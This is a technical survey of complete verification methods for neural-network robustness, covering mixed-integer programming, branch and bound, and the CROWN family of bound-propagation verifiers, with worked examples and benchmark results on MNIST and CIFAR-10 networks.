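For each ReLU, the verifier first computes bounds with interval arithmetic. If these show that the ReLU is stable, it stops, since tighter bounds would not change the encoding. Otherwise it solves a linear program for the upper bound. If the result is zero or less, the ReLU is always inactive and the lower bound isn't needed. If the result is positive, the verifier solves a second linear program for the lower bound. In the first layer it uses only interval arithmetic, because the bounds there are already exact.

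The verifier also shortens the list of rival classes. It searches for an image on which the highest rival score exceeds the score of the correct class, and each rival adds one binary variable to the encoding of that maximum. If the bounds place the score for frog between 2.1 and 3.4 and the score for ship between −1.0 and 0.8, ship can never have the highest score, so the verifier drops it. If the bounds eliminate every rival, the image is robust and no search is necessary.

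None of the earlier mixed-integer verifiers had public code, so Tjeng and colleagues estimated the value of their improvements by removing them one at a time. They used a small convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs and an epsilon of 0.1. The table lists the mean time per image in seconds.

| Version of the verifier | Computing bounds | Solving | Total | Mean nodes | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
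| Complete | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Linear programs without interval arithmetic first | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Bounds for all possible images | 1.49 | 56.47 | 57.96 | 650 | 0.47% |
| −M and M instead of l and u | 4,465.11 | 133.03 | 4,598.15 | 1,279 | 3.00% |

Starting with interval arithmetic halves the total time but leaves the search tree unchanged, as expected, since this shortcut loses no useful precision. The third version computes bounds that hold for every possible image, not just those within epsilon of the one being verified. Computing them takes about an hour, which the table leaves out, but they can then be reused for the whole test set. However, they are so loose that the mean number of nodes rises from about 2 to 650.

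Using −M and M makes the verifier about 1,300 times slower. Nearly all of the extra time goes into computing bounds, presumably because the linear programs for later layers contain the looser triangles of earlier ones, so fewer ReLUs turn out to be stable. The mean time of 4,598 seconds exceeds the 1,200-second limit because it applies only to solving the main problem.

The choice of solver also matters. On the same network, Gurobi averaged 3.5 seconds and settled every image. The open-source solvers Cbc and GLPK averaged 18.9 and 35.8 seconds, and GLPK timed out on almost 4% of the images. In the Reluplex comparison, Gurobi had timed out whenever it had to split cases, so a general-purpose solver can do far better when it receives tight bounds.

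Tjeng and colleagues report that their verifier was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex on the MNIST networks with 20 neurons per layer. They took the Reluplex times from Weng and colleagues, who ran their experiments on a single thread, whereas the new verifier had eight processors. The extra processors could account for a speedup of about eight times, which is far less than the reported difference.

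### The CIFAR-10 results

The CIFAR-10 experiments used two networks that Wong and colleagues had designed and trained: the small convolutional network with 6,244 ReLUs, tested at epsilon 2/255, and a residual network, tested at 8/255. The residual network has nine convolutional layers followed by fully connected layers of 4,096 and 1,000 neurons. Its shortcut connections, which add the output of one layer to that of a later one, are linear and so need no binary variables. Both runs used eight 2.2 GHz processors with 8 GB of memory, and the same limit of 1,200 seconds per image.

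| | Small network, 2/255 | Residual network, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLUs | 6,244 | 107,496 |
| Always active (mean) | 4,185 | 96,122 |
| Always inactive (mean) | 1,687 | 9,468 |
| Unstable (mean) | 371 | 1,906 |
| Classes ruled out (mean) | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Time per image (mean) | 22.4 s | 15.2 s |
| Nodes: mean / median / maximum | 196 / 0 / 51,010 | 41 / 0 / 5,022 |
| Error on unaltered images | 39.14% | 72.93% |
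| Adversarial error, lower bound | 49.84% | 77.29% |
| Adversarial error, upper bound | 50.20% | 77.60% |

Adversarial error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies or can be made to misclassify by a perturbation within epsilon. The lower bound counts images with a known counterexample, and the upper bound adds those on which the verifier ran out of time. The bounds differ by 0.36 percentage points (36 of the 10,000 test images) for the small network and 0.31 points (31 images) for the residual network. Verified accuracy was 49.80% for the small network and 22.40% for the residual network.

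On the small network, 95% of images needed at most one search node. The mean is 196 because a few images were very hard. One in a hundred needed more than 4,000 nodes, and one in a thousand needed nearly 30,000 or more. The hardest 5% of images therefore account for over 99% of the nodes. On a network like this, the average running time is a poor guide to how long a typical image takes, and a stricter time limit would have left only a few more images undecided.

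On some MNIST networks, the verifier determined whether each test image had an adversarial example, which gave the exact adversarial error for the first time. The error was 4.38% for the 4,804-ReLU network in the ablation. Attacks had given a lower bound of 4.11%, and the best previous proofs had given an upper bound of 5.82%. Verifying the whole test set took about ten hours.

### What the running time depended on

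Tjeng and colleagues compared several MNIST networks at epsilon 0.1, including two with the same 4,804-ReLU design. If the total number of ReLUs determined verification time, these two would take about equally long.

| MNIST network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable | Classes ruled out | Mean time | Mean nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | certified | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s | 1.9 |
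| Small convolutional | adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 135.7 s | 750 |
| Large convolutional | certified | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46.3 s | 8.2 |
| One hidden layer | certified | 500 | 298 | 0.0 | 312.4 s | 4,641 |

Of the two small convolutional networks, the one trained adversarially, on images altered by an attack, took 39 times as long to verify as the one with certified training. Certified training minimises a computed bound on the worst-case loss, which tends to make ReLUs stable, and the adversarially trained network had 4.5 times as many unstable ReLUs. The verifier timed out on 3% of that network's images, so the difference in time would have been even larger without the time limit.

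The number of unstable ReLUs therefore predicts how much computation verification takes better than the total does, but not reliably. The large convolutional network and the network with one hidden layer both have about 300 unstable ReLUs, yet the second, with about a hundredth as many ReLUs in total, took nearly seven times as long and needed over 500 times as many nodes. The table shows that they differ in how many classes the initial bounds ruled out, which was about seven for the large network and none for the other. The bounds on the second network's scores must have been loose compared with the differences between the scores.

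The same holds for the CIFAR-10 networks, where the residual network had five times as many unstable ReLUs as the small one but took about a third less time. This comparison may depend, however, on how the averages count misclassified images. The verifier has nothing to search for on these images, because the unaltered photograph is already a counterexample, and the residual network misclassifies 73% of the test set. If the averages include these images at close to zero seconds each, the remaining images took about 56 seconds each on the residual network and 37 on the small one.

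The residual network would then have taken about 50% longer than the other network, but it would still have needed fewer than half as many nodes per image. On either reading, the work increased less than fivefold with five times as many unstable ReLUs, although the worst case allows an exponential increase. Many of these ReLUs probably had little effect on the margin, or had such small gaps that the relaxation was tight enough without a split.

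Another experiment kept the number of ReLUs the same but changed the weights of the network with one hidden layer, many of which were close to zero. The team set the smallest 80% of the weights in the hidden layer and the smallest 25% in the output layer to exactly zero, and rescaled the rest. The error on unaltered images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, while the mean time fell from 312 to 70 seconds and the share of timeouts from 16.45% to 3.23%. Removing 90% of the hidden layer's weights cut the mean time to 22 seconds, but the error on unaltered images rose to 4.93%, and the share of images with a known counterexample rose from 14.36% to 17.97%.

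### How much of the scale came from training

Tjeng and colleagues report results on networks with over 100,000 ReLUs, which they describe as several orders of magnitude more than any earlier complete verifier had handled. The count is correct, and they acknowledge that the verifier succeeded because most of those ReLUs were stable. But the comparison with earlier work is generous to their verifier, because both CIFAR-10 networks had undergone certified training, unlike the MNIST networks on which Reluplex had performed poorly.

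In the residual network, more than 98% of the ReLUs were stable around an average image, so the verifier had to consider only about 1,900 of the 107,496. The team tested the network at an epsilon of 8/255, the value Wong and colleagues had used to train it. Results on MNIST suggest that this match matters a great deal. In the small convolutional network trained for an epsilon of 0.1, the number of unstable ReLUs rose sharply once the test epsilon passed 0.102.

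This stability came with very poor accuracy. The residual network's error on unaltered images was 73%, compared with 90% for random guessing among the ten classes. A network that reacts so little to changes in its input is easier to verify, but it also has trouble telling the classes apart.

Certified training had also made the network easy for an incomplete verifier. Before the mixed-integer runs, an attack had shown that the adversarial error was at least 76.52%, and an incomplete method had proved that it was at most 78.52%, which left only 200 of the 10,000 images undecided. The complete verifier found counterexamples for 77 of them, proved 92 robust and ran out of time on 31. For the small network, it settled 500 of the 536 undecided images. The earlier methods had failed on all of these images, so the complete verifier did improve on them, but by much less than the figure of 100,000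 ReLUs suggests.

The study includes no CIFAR-10 network with ordinary or adversarial training. Weng and colleagues applied their fast incomplete method to ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks, and their results suggest that these are much harder to verify. On a five-layer network with 2,048 neurons per layer, the method certified an average radius of 0.0017 against a randomly chosen rival class, less than half of 1/255. The nearest adversarial examples their attack found were at about 0.0235, almost 14 times as far away. A complete verifier would have to close such a gap by splitting, and Weng and colleagues had already found it impractical to solve even one relaxed linear program on networks with more than about 4,000 neurons.

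### Mixed-integer programming in later verifiers

By 2025 the leading verifiers had largely moved to other methods but still used mixed-integer programming on small problems. According to the tool descriptions reproduced in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the winner, α,β-CROWN, relies mainly on branch and bound, with bound propagation on a graphics processor in place of linear programs. For smaller networks it also uses the mixed-integer formulation, after tightening the pre-activation bounds by its own method. Tjeng and colleagues had similarly suggested adding a method between interval arithmetic and linear programming in speed and precision.

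α,β-CROWN is the only one of the six highest-placed tools whose description mentions mixed-integer programming. Other tools keep different features of the early solvers. NeuralSAT, which came second, uses Gurobi only for linear programs. Like Planet in 2017, it searches over phases as a SAT solver does and learns from contradictions.

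## Branch and bound on three small networks, from linear programs to GPUs

Between 2019 and 2021, the fastest complete verifiers moved from general-purpose solvers to branch and bound on graphics processors (GPUs). Much of the evidence for how much this helped comes from one set of problems, which Lu and Kumar published in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019). The set has hundreds of verification problems for each of three CIFAR-10 networks they trained, called Base, Wide and Deep, none with more than 7,000 ReLUs. Over those two years, the average time per problem on Deep fell from about 46 minutes to 6 seconds.

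### The Base, Wide and Deep benchmark

Base has two convolutional layers, with 8 and 16 filters, and both halve the width and height of the image. Wide has twice as many filters as Base. Deep has four convolutional layers of 8 filters each, and only the first and last halve the width and height. All three networks end with a fully connected layer of 100 ReLUs, followed by ten output scores.

| Network | ReLUs in convolutional layers | Fully connected | Total |
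|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2,048 + 1,024 | 100 | 3,172 |
| Wide | 4,096 + 2,048 | 100 | 6,244 |
| Deep | 2,048 + 2,048 + 2,048 + 512 | 100 | 6,756 |

These totals match Lu and Kumar's. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives 3,756 for Deep, which must be a misprint, because the first two layers alone have 4,096 ReLUs.

Lu and Kumar trained their networks with a certified training method by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, which makes them easier to verify than ordinary networks of the same size. To keep the problems hard, they chose a separate epsilon for each image. A small epsilon leaves most ReLUs stable, and a large one makes a counterexample easy to find. The hardest problems have an epsilon in between, where many ReLUs are unstable but the property still holds.

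They searched for such values by bisection with BaBSR, a branch-and-bound verifier that was then the strongest available on convolutional networks. They kept only values of epsilon at which BaBSR either proved the property or timed out. The time limit was one hour on Base and two hours on the other networks. Each problem concerns a single rival class, chosen at random, so the verifier bounds one margin instead of nine. Base has 1,666 problems, which Lu and Kumar call easy if BaBSR solved them within 800 seconds and hard if it needed more than 2,400. Wide has 300 problems and Deep has 250.

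On Base, a typical subproblem has about 1,300 unstable ReLUs (41% of the total), compared with 6% in the small CIFAR-10 network of Tjeng and colleagues. Wide has the same layers as that network and also underwent certified training. Tjeng and colleagues settled nearly every image on their network, but the mixed-integer verifier MIPplanet timed out after two hours on 74% of the Wide problems. The two networks have different weights, but the choice of epsilon probably explains most of the difference in results.

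Lu and Kumar also ran Tjeng and colleagues' verifier on 100 of the Base problems. With a one-hour limit, it took 2,737 seconds on average, compared with 1,732 for MIPplanet.

### The branch-and-bound loop

Branch and bound divides a problem into subproblems and bounds the smallest margin in each. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, describe a general version of the method and show that Reluplex and Planet are special cases. When the question is only whether the margin stays positive, the method works as follows.

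1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation set. If it is above zero, the proof is complete. Otherwise, put the whole problem on a list.
2. Take a subproblem off the list, choose one of its unstable ReLUs, and create two new subproblems, one with the ReLU active and the other with it inactive.
3. For each new subproblem, run the network on one permitted image. If the margin there is zero or negative, the image is a counterexample and the search ends.
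4. Compute a lower bound for each new subproblem from a relaxation. If it is above zero, discard the subproblem as proved. Otherwise, add it to the list.
5. Go back to step 2 unless the list is empty. An empty list means that the property holds.

At any moment, the lowest bound on the list is a valid lower bound for the whole problem, so a verifier can stop early and still report it. The choice of ReLU in step 2 affects how many subproblems the search needs, and the method in step 4 largely determines how long each one takes.

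Bunel and colleagues give a small example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2. The network's output is

−ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂),

and the task is to prove that it always exceeds −5. The true minimum is −4. Interval arithmetic gives −8, because it allows both ReLUs to output 4 at once, so the verifier has to split. If x₁ + x₂ is at least zero, the second ReLU outputs zero and the bound rises to −4. The other branch is symmetrical, and one split completes the proof. The triangle relaxation gives −4 immediately and needs no split, but it requires more computation.

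### The cost of a linear program for every subproblem

BaBSR computes the bound in step 4 by solving a linear program that contains a triangle for every unstable ReLU. Lu and Kumar report that one program took about 1.1 seconds on Base, 4.9 on Wide and 9.6 on Deep. Wide and Deep have about twice as many ReLUs as Base, so solving time grew much faster than the number of ReLUs. For Wide and Deep, dividing BaBSR's average time by its average number of subproblems gives almost the same times as those reported for one linear program, which suggests that BaBSR spent nearly all its time solving linear programs.

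At these speeds, a verifier can process about 3,300 subproblems an hour on Base, 730 on Wide and 375 on Deep. A search tree in which every branch continues for ten levels has 2,047 subproblems, so an hour is enough for ten complete levels on Base, eight on Wide and seven on Deep. But a Base subproblem has about 1,300 ReLUs left to split, and the verifier can succeed only if most branches reach a positive bound after a few splits.

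Lu and Kumar kept all three networks small because a larger one would have left time for too few splits to make comparing branching rules worthwhile. Faster hardware could not easily solve this problem, because linear programming solvers are difficult to run in parallel on a GPU, which performs thousands of simple operations at once.

### Bounds without a solver

A verifier can bound the linear program's minimum without solving it exactly. Every linear program has a dual, a related maximisation problem in which any permitted choice of variables gives a valid lower bound on the original minimum. The verifier can stop improving these variables at any point and still have a valid bound, though stopping early makes it looser.

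Lagrangian decomposition, which Rudy Bunel, Alessandro De Palma and others applied to verification in 2020, uses this idea to separate the layers. The output of one layer is the input of the next, and the method gives each layer its own copy of these shared values so that a GPU can solve each layer separately with a formula. A multiplier on each pair of copies penalises any difference between them, and the method adjusts these multipliers step by step to raise the bound. The bound can be no tighter than the linear program's, and according to Xu and colleagues the method typically takes hundreds of steps for a single subproblem.

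CROWN, an incomplete verifier from 2018, computes a bound on the margin in a single pass. It writes the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs and replaces each unstable ReLU with a straight line. It then rewrites the sum in terms of the previous layer's outputs and repeats these steps until only pixel values remain. The line lies below the ReLU function if the ReLU's weight is positive and above it if the weight is negative, since a large output would then lower the margin.

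The earlier one-input example shows how this works. Its margin is

m(x) = 0.6 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.5),

with x between −1 and 1. The first ReLU, A, has a negative weight, so CROWN replaces it with the upper side of its triangle, (x + 1)/2. The second, B, has a positive weight. Any line α(x − 0.5) with a slope α between 0 and 1 stays on or below the function, so there is a choice. Substituting both lines gives

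m(x) ≥ 0.1 − 0.5α + (α − 0.5)x.

The smallest value of the right-hand side over the range of x is

0.1 − 0.5α − |α − 0.5|.

A slope of 0 gives a bound of −0.4, the same as interval arithmetic. A slope of 1 gives −0.9, and a slope of 0.5 gives −0.15, the same as the linear program with triangles.

For a CIFAR-10 image, the lower bound is a weighted sum of the 3,072 pixel values plus a constant, so the last step is the same as interval arithmetic for a first-layer neuron. CROWN uses the same backward pass to find the bounds l and u for each hidden ReLU, treating its pre-activation as the network's output.

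### Tuning the slopes

CROWN sets the slopes by a quick fixed rule. Xu and colleagues instead tune them by gradient ascent, a method now known as α-CROWN. In the example, the bound rises by 0.5 for each unit of slope until the slope reaches 0.5, so raising the slope from zero in small steps reaches the best value. Xu and colleagues used up to 100 steps for the initial problem and up to 10 for each subproblem.

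Tuning can even produce a better bound than the linear program. The linear program uses triangles whose corners depend on bounds l and u computed in advance. In α-CROWN, the slopes in early layers also affect l and u in later ones, so the same gradient steps can shrink the triangles. In one example that Xu and colleagues plot, the tuned bound started well below the linear program's and soon rose above it. A new linear program built from the improved triangles gave a slightly tighter bound than tuning did.

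Bound propagation consists mainly of matrix multiplications, so a GPU can process many subproblems at once. Xu and colleagues used batches of 400 subproblems on Base and 200 on Wide and Deep. They also tested the two improvements separately. The table shows the average time per problem in seconds, with a one-hour limit.

| Version | Base, easy | Base, hard | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR with linear programs | 522 | 2,875 | 3,326 | 2,855 |
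| Batches, untuned slopes | 587 | 3,014 | 3,457 | 2,999 |
| Tuned slopes, no batches | 94 | 1,384 | 737 | 287 |
| Tuned slopes and batches | 12 | 634 | 375 | 82 |

Batching alone made the verifier slightly slower than BaBSR. With untuned slopes, the bounds were so loose that splitting hardly improved them, so the GPU processed many subproblems to little effect. Tuning the slopes alone made the verifier two to ten times faster than BaBSR, and adding batching made it another two to nine times faster.

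All these runs used one core of an Intel i7-7700K processor, and the GPU methods also used one Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti. Lagrangian decomposition with the same branching rule was slower than α-CROWN on Wide and Deep, where it averaged 511 and 230 seconds. On the hard Base problems, the two methods took almost the same time, at 628 and 634 seconds. Even without a GPU, α-CROWN was significantly faster than BaBSR.

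### What bound propagation misses after a split

A split removes a ReLU's triangle and also restricts the set of permitted images, but CROWN and α-CROWN ignore the restriction.

Suppose the verifier in the example splits B and looks at the active branch. B's output is now exactly x − 0.5. If A keeps its old triangle, the bound becomes

m(x) ≥ 0.6 − (x + 1)/2 + (x − 0.5) = −0.4 + 0.5x.

The minimum for x from −1 to 1 is −0.9, at x = −1. But the branch contains only x ≥ 0.5, so this bound comes from an input outside the branch. It is also worse than the −0.15 the verifier had before splitting.

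This weakness can prevent a proof altogether. Xu and colleagues describe a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always zero. Splitting both ReLUs produces four cases, two of which are impossible because they require x to be both negative and non-negative. Bound propagation still gives these two cases a lower bound of −1, and no ReLU is left to split. A verifier that relies on bound propagation alone is therefore incomplete. Xu and colleagues restored completeness by switching to linear programs, which can detect that no input satisfies the constraints, when the list of unsettled subproblems reached 12,000.

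### The β bound for one split

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a way to include the restriction in the backward pass. Let f(x) be the function to bound and z(x) the pre-activation of the ReLU that the verifier has made active. Every image in the branch has z(x) ≥ 0. Subtracting β times z(x), where β is any number from zero upward, can therefore only lower the function within the branch:

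f(x) ≥ f(x) − βz(x) whenever z(x) ≥ 0.

The minimum of the right-hand side over the branch is thus a valid lower bound. Taking the minimum over the whole perturbation set P instead can only reduce it further, so the bound remains valid:

minimum of f(x) over x in P with z(x) ≥ 0 ≥ minimum of [ f(x) − βz(x) ] over x in P.

Bound propagation can handle the right-hand side because it no longer contains the restriction. For an inactive ReLU, the verifier adds βz(x) instead of subtracting it.

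In the example, z(x) is x − 0.5, and the bound on the active branch becomes

−0.4 + 0.5x − β(x − 0.5) = −0.4 + 0.5β + (0.5 − β)x.

With β at zero, the minimum is again −0.9. At β = 0.5, the terms in x cancel and the bound is −0.15 everywhere. Raising β further lowers the bound. The best value, −0.15, is what a linear program would give for this branch with the same triangle for A.

For an image, suppose that f and z are weighted sums of the pixel values, with weights aᵢ and pᵢ, plus constants. If no value reaches 0 or 1, the bound around the original image x₀ is

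f(x₀) − βz(x₀) − ε Σ |aᵢ − βpᵢ|.

This function of β has a single peak or a flat top, so gradient ascent will not get stuck at a lower peak. When the split ReLU is in a deeper layer, z is not yet a weighted sum of pixels, so the backward pass subtracts β from the weight of z at that layer and continues as usual. This requires only a small change to an existing CROWN program. If there are several splits, each has its own multiplier.

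Wang and colleagues prove that, with the best slopes and multipliers, β-CROWN gives exactly the same bound as the linear program with the same splits and fixed values of l and u. β-CROWN can also recompute l and u inside the branch. In the example, the verifier finds a lower bound on A's pre-activation by minimising x − β′(x − 0.5), where β′ is a separate multiplier. Setting β′ to 1 gives a lower bound of 0.5, so A is stable and outputs exactly x. The margin is then 0.6 − x + x − 0.5 = 0.1 throughout the branch, so the branch is verified.

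On a real network, choosing separate slopes and multipliers for the bounds of every hidden ReLU would require too many variables. Wang and colleagues let the ReLUs in each layer share slopes and multipliers, which loses some precision. The results remain valid because any slope between 0 and 1 and any nonnegative multiplier give a true lower bound.

### Why the method is complete

Once the verifier has split every unstable ReLU, each subproblem is an exact linear program. If at least one image satisfies its constraints, strong duality guarantees that the best multipliers give the true minimum, not just a lower bound. Solving every feasible subproblem therefore determines the sign of the smallest margin.

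If the phases contradict each other, the bound can rise without limit. In the one-input example, this happens when A is inactive and B is active. CROWN still computes a margin of 0.1 + x for this case and reports −0.9. With a multiplier β₁ for A and β₂ for B, the function becomes

0.1 + x + β₁x − β₂(x − 0.5).

If β₂ = β₁ + 1, the terms in x cancel and leave 0.6 + 0.5β₁, which the verifier can make arbitrarily large by increasing β₁. It can therefore discard the case without solving a linear program.

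The proof assumes that the verifier finds the best multipliers, but in practice the verifier takes a limited number of gradient steps. The proof also assumes unlimited time, as proofs of completeness do for any verifier.

### Results on the three networks

Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN with earlier verifiers on 100 problems per network, with a one-hour limit per problem. Each cell in the table gives the average time in seconds, the average number of subproblems and the share of problems that timed out. BaBSR refers to both a verifier and the branching rule it uses. FSB is a later branching rule that tests a few candidate ReLUs before choosing one.

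| Method for bounds | Branching rule | Hardware | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | BaBSR | CPU | 2,368 / 1,021 / 36% | 2,871 / 813 / 49% | 2,751 / 401 / 39% |
| Mixed-integer solver (MIPplanet) | random | CPU | 2,850 / – / 68% | 2,418 / – / 46% | 2,302 / – / 40% |
| Linear programs | learned | CPU, with GPU for the rule | 1,795 / 565 / 33% | 1,367 / 373 / 15% | 1,055 / 132 / 4% |
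| Lagrangian decomposition | BaBSR | GPU | 808 / 195,480 / 20% | 506 / 74,203 / 10% | 266 / 12,723 / 4% |
| Lagrangian decomposition | FSB | GPU | 309 / 38,239 / 7% | 166 / 11,214 / 4% | 10.5 / 368 / 0% |
| Relaxation tighter than triangles | BaBSR | GPU | 382 / 12,005 / 7% | 166 / 2,233 / 3% | 190 / 2,492 / 2% |
| α-CROWN | BaBSR | GPU | 695 / 119,523 / 17% | 496 / 80,520 / 9% | 106 / 2,455 / 1% |
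| β-CROWN | BaBSR | GPU | 226 / 509,609 / 6% | 118 / 217,691 / 3% | 6.1 / 205 / 0% |
| β-CROWN | FSB | GPU | 118 / 208,018 / 3% | 78 / 116,913 / 2% | 5.7 / 41 / 0% |

The figures for the earlier verifiers come from their own authors, whose machines may differ, so small differences in time mean little. The comparison by Xu and colleagues is more reliable because it used a single machine. It omits β-CROWN but confirms a large gap between linear programs and GPU methods. BaBSR timed out on 35.2% of the hard Base problems and α-CROWN on 13.0%, although both used the same branching rule.

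The effect of β depends on the network. On Deep, β-CROWN needed about a twelfth as many subproblems as α-CROWN with the same rule, as one would expect from tighter bounds. On Base it processed four times as many but finished in a third of the time and timed out on far fewer problems. Much of the gain on Base therefore came from handling each subproblem faster, perhaps with some help from newer hardware.

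Deep was the easiest network for β-CROWN despite having the most ReLUs, and the smallest network, Base, was the hardest. This is probably because of how Lu and Kumar selected the problems. BaBSR had solved every Deep problem within two hours, which at 9.6 seconds per linear program is only enough time for about 750 subproblems. The Deep problems therefore had small search trees, and they became easy once each bound took milliseconds. The Base problems could have much larger trees, and the hard ones included many that BaBSR had never solved. So comparing the three networks gives little evidence of how difficulty depends on size.

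### Verified accuracy on other CIFAR-10 networks

Wang and colleagues also measured β-CROWN's verified accuracy on other researchers' CIFAR-10 networks. In this setting the verifier stops early and reports whatever it has proved. The table shows results from 2021. The upper limit is the share of images that a PGD attack failed to change to another class. They tested the first three networks on 1,000 images each and the other four on 200 each, with epsilon at 2/255 for those four.

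| Network | CROWN | β-CROWN | Upper limit | Mean time, β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvSmall | 35.9% | 46.3% | 48.1% | 6.8 s |
| ConvBig | 42.1% | 51.6% | 55.0% | 15.3 s |
| ResNet | 24.1% | 24.8% | 24.8% | 1.6 s |
| CNN-A-Adv | 35.5% | 44.0% | 50.0% | 5.8 s |
| CNN-A-Mix | 23.5% | 41.5% | 53.0% | 49.6 s |
| CNN-B-Adv | 21.5% | 46.5% | 65.0% | 32.2 s |
| CNN-B-Adv-4 | 43.5% | 54.0% | 63.5% | 11.6 s |

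On ResNet, β-CROWN reached the upper limit, so no images remained undecided. But CROWN had already come within 0.7 percentage points of that limit in a single pass, and only about a quarter of the images were robust. The last four networks had undergone adversarial training, which is not designed to make networks easy to verify. On CNN-B-Adv, branch and bound more than doubled the verified accuracy, but 37 of the 200 images (18.5%) were neither proved robust nor successfully attacked.

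Until then, the tightest bounds for such networks usually came from semidefinite programming, which uses a more complex relaxation than linear constraints. SDP-FO, the semidefinite method in the comparison, proved 32.8% of the images robust on CNN-B-Adv and took more than 25 hours per image. β-CROWN, which computes many quick, fairly loose bounds on small subproblems instead of one slow, tight bound on the whole problem, proved 46.5% in about half a minute per image.

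### What a faster bound buys

Computing bounds faster lets a verifier examine more subproblems in the same time, but each further level of splitting may double the number it needs to examine. At that rate, a thousandfold speedup allows only about ten more levels, since 2^10 is 1,024.

On the Base network, β-CROWN with the BaBSR branching rule averaged 0.44 milliseconds per subproblem, compared with 1.1 seconds for a linear program. That is about 2,500 times as fast, although the hardware differs and the GPU processes many subproblems at once. In an hour, β-CROWN could examine about 8 million subproblems, enough to complete 21 levels of the search tree, compared with ten using linear programs. About 1,300 ReLUs are unstable, so the verifier still depends on most branches ending early.

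Eleven extra levels were still enough for most of the benchmark. If the averages count each timeout as 3,600 seconds, BaBSR took about 28 minutes per problem on the Base problems it solved, and β-CROWN with FSB took about 10 seconds per problem on the 97 it solved. β-CROWN with FSB did not solve the other three within an hour. A gap this large between solved and unsolved problems is typical of exponential growth. If every branch of a ten-second problem needed nine more levels, the problem would take 512 times as long, or about 85 minutes.

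Tighter bounds and better branching rules can reduce the number of levels needed. The relaxation tighter than triangles required about 12,000 subproblems per Base problem, while β-CROWN with the same branching rule required 42 times as many. However, each subproblem took about 70 times as long with the tighter relaxation, so the two methods timed out on similar shares of the problems, 7% with the tighter relaxation and 6% with β-CROWN. Replacing BaBSR with the FSB branching rule in β-CROWN cut the average number of subproblems by more than half and timeouts from 6% to 3%.

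## Choosing which ReLU to split

Branching rules such as BaBSR and FSB differ only in which ReLU they split next. At a typical step on the Base network, a verifier has about 1,300 unstable ReLUs to choose from. A poor choice can make the search tree far larger than necessary, but it can't make a proof wrong.

### How a poor first split multiplies the work

The earlier one-input example shows the effect once it has some less important ReLUs. Keep the margin 0.6 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.5), and add three weak terms of the form

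0.08 × [0.5 − ReLU(y) + ReLU(y − 0.5)],

each with its own input y between −1 and 1. A weak term is never negative, so the true smallest margin is still 0.1. The triangle relaxation allows each weak term to fall to −0.02 and the original part to −0.15, which gives a first lower bound of −0.21.

Suppose the verifier splits A, the ReLU with pre-activation x. The bound rises to 0.54 in the inactive branch and 0.04 in the active one, so the proof needs only two subproblems. Now suppose the verifier starts by splitting the first ReLU in each weak term and leaves A until last.

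| Splits so far | Subproblems at this level | Lowest bound | Highest bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weak ReLU | 2 | −0.19 | −0.15 |
| Two weak ReLUs | 4 | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Three weak ReLUs | 8 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Three weak ReLUs, then A | 16 | 0.10 | 0.72 |

This order takes 30 subproblems instead of two. With twelve weak terms of weight 0.02, the first bound is again −0.21. Splitting A first still takes two subproblems, but leaving A until last takes 16,382.

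A single mistake adds much less work. If the verifier splits one weak ReLU and then A, it needs six subproblems. But Lu and Kumar observed that a few poor choices early in a search could greatly increase the total number of splits. They also observed that a rule that chooses badly for one subproblem is likely to choose badly again for the two subproblems created by the split, because they resemble their parent.

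### BaBSR's estimate

Strong branching, the obvious remedy, is far too slow for routine use. It tries splitting every unstable ReLU, computes bounds for both resulting subproblems, and keeps the best split. When Lu and Kumar applied it to about 140 ReLUs on Base, solving two linear programs for each, one decision took roughly 200 seconds. At that rate, testing all 1,300 ReLUs would take about half an hour.

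BaBSR replaces these trials with a formula, which De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, set out alongside their own rule. Let g be the amount by which the computed margin falls when the ReLU's output rises by one, and let b be the constant added in its pre-activation. The upper side of the ReLU's triangle has slope r = u/(u − l), and the triangle's largest gap is h = −lu/(u − l). The score is

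s = | max(0, gb) − rgb − h·max(0, g) |.

The last two terms estimate how much the relaxed ReLU takes off the margin now. The first estimates what it would take off after a split, which is 0 if the ReLU is inactive and gb if it is active. BaBSR splits the ReLU with the largest s. If even that score is below a threshold, it uses a backup score instead:

t = h·max(0, g).

In the example, A has a score of 0.5, B has 0.375, and the ReLUs in the weak terms have 0.04 or less, so BaBSR correctly chooses A. A single backward pass through the network gives the scores of all its ReLUs. The scores are rough because the formula does not follow the effect of a split back through earlier layers. Splitting A, for instance, raises the bound by 0.75 in one branch and 0.25 in the other, compared with its score of 0.5.

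### Learning to imitate the slow rule

Lu and Kumar trained a graph neural network (GNN) to predict which ReLU strong branching would choose. The GNN takes the network under verification as its input graph. It stores 64 numbers for each neuron and updates them in two rounds of forward and backward passes, using the weights, the bounds and the solution of the current linear program. A small scoring network then turns each neuron's numbers into a score.

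The training data came from running strong branching on subproblems of the Base network. If a subproblem has lower bound L and a split produces bounds L₁ and L₂, the quality of the split is

m = [ min(L₁, 0) + min(L₂, 0) − 2L ] / (−2L).

A split scores 1 if it proves both new subproblems and 0 if it improves neither bound. In the example, splitting A scores 1 and splitting a weak ReLU scores 0.19. To guard against repeated mistakes, Lu and Kumar's verifier also tried BaBSR's choice whenever the GNN's choice scored below 0.2, and kept the better of the two. On Base, BaBSR's choice replaced the GNN's in about 7% of decisions.

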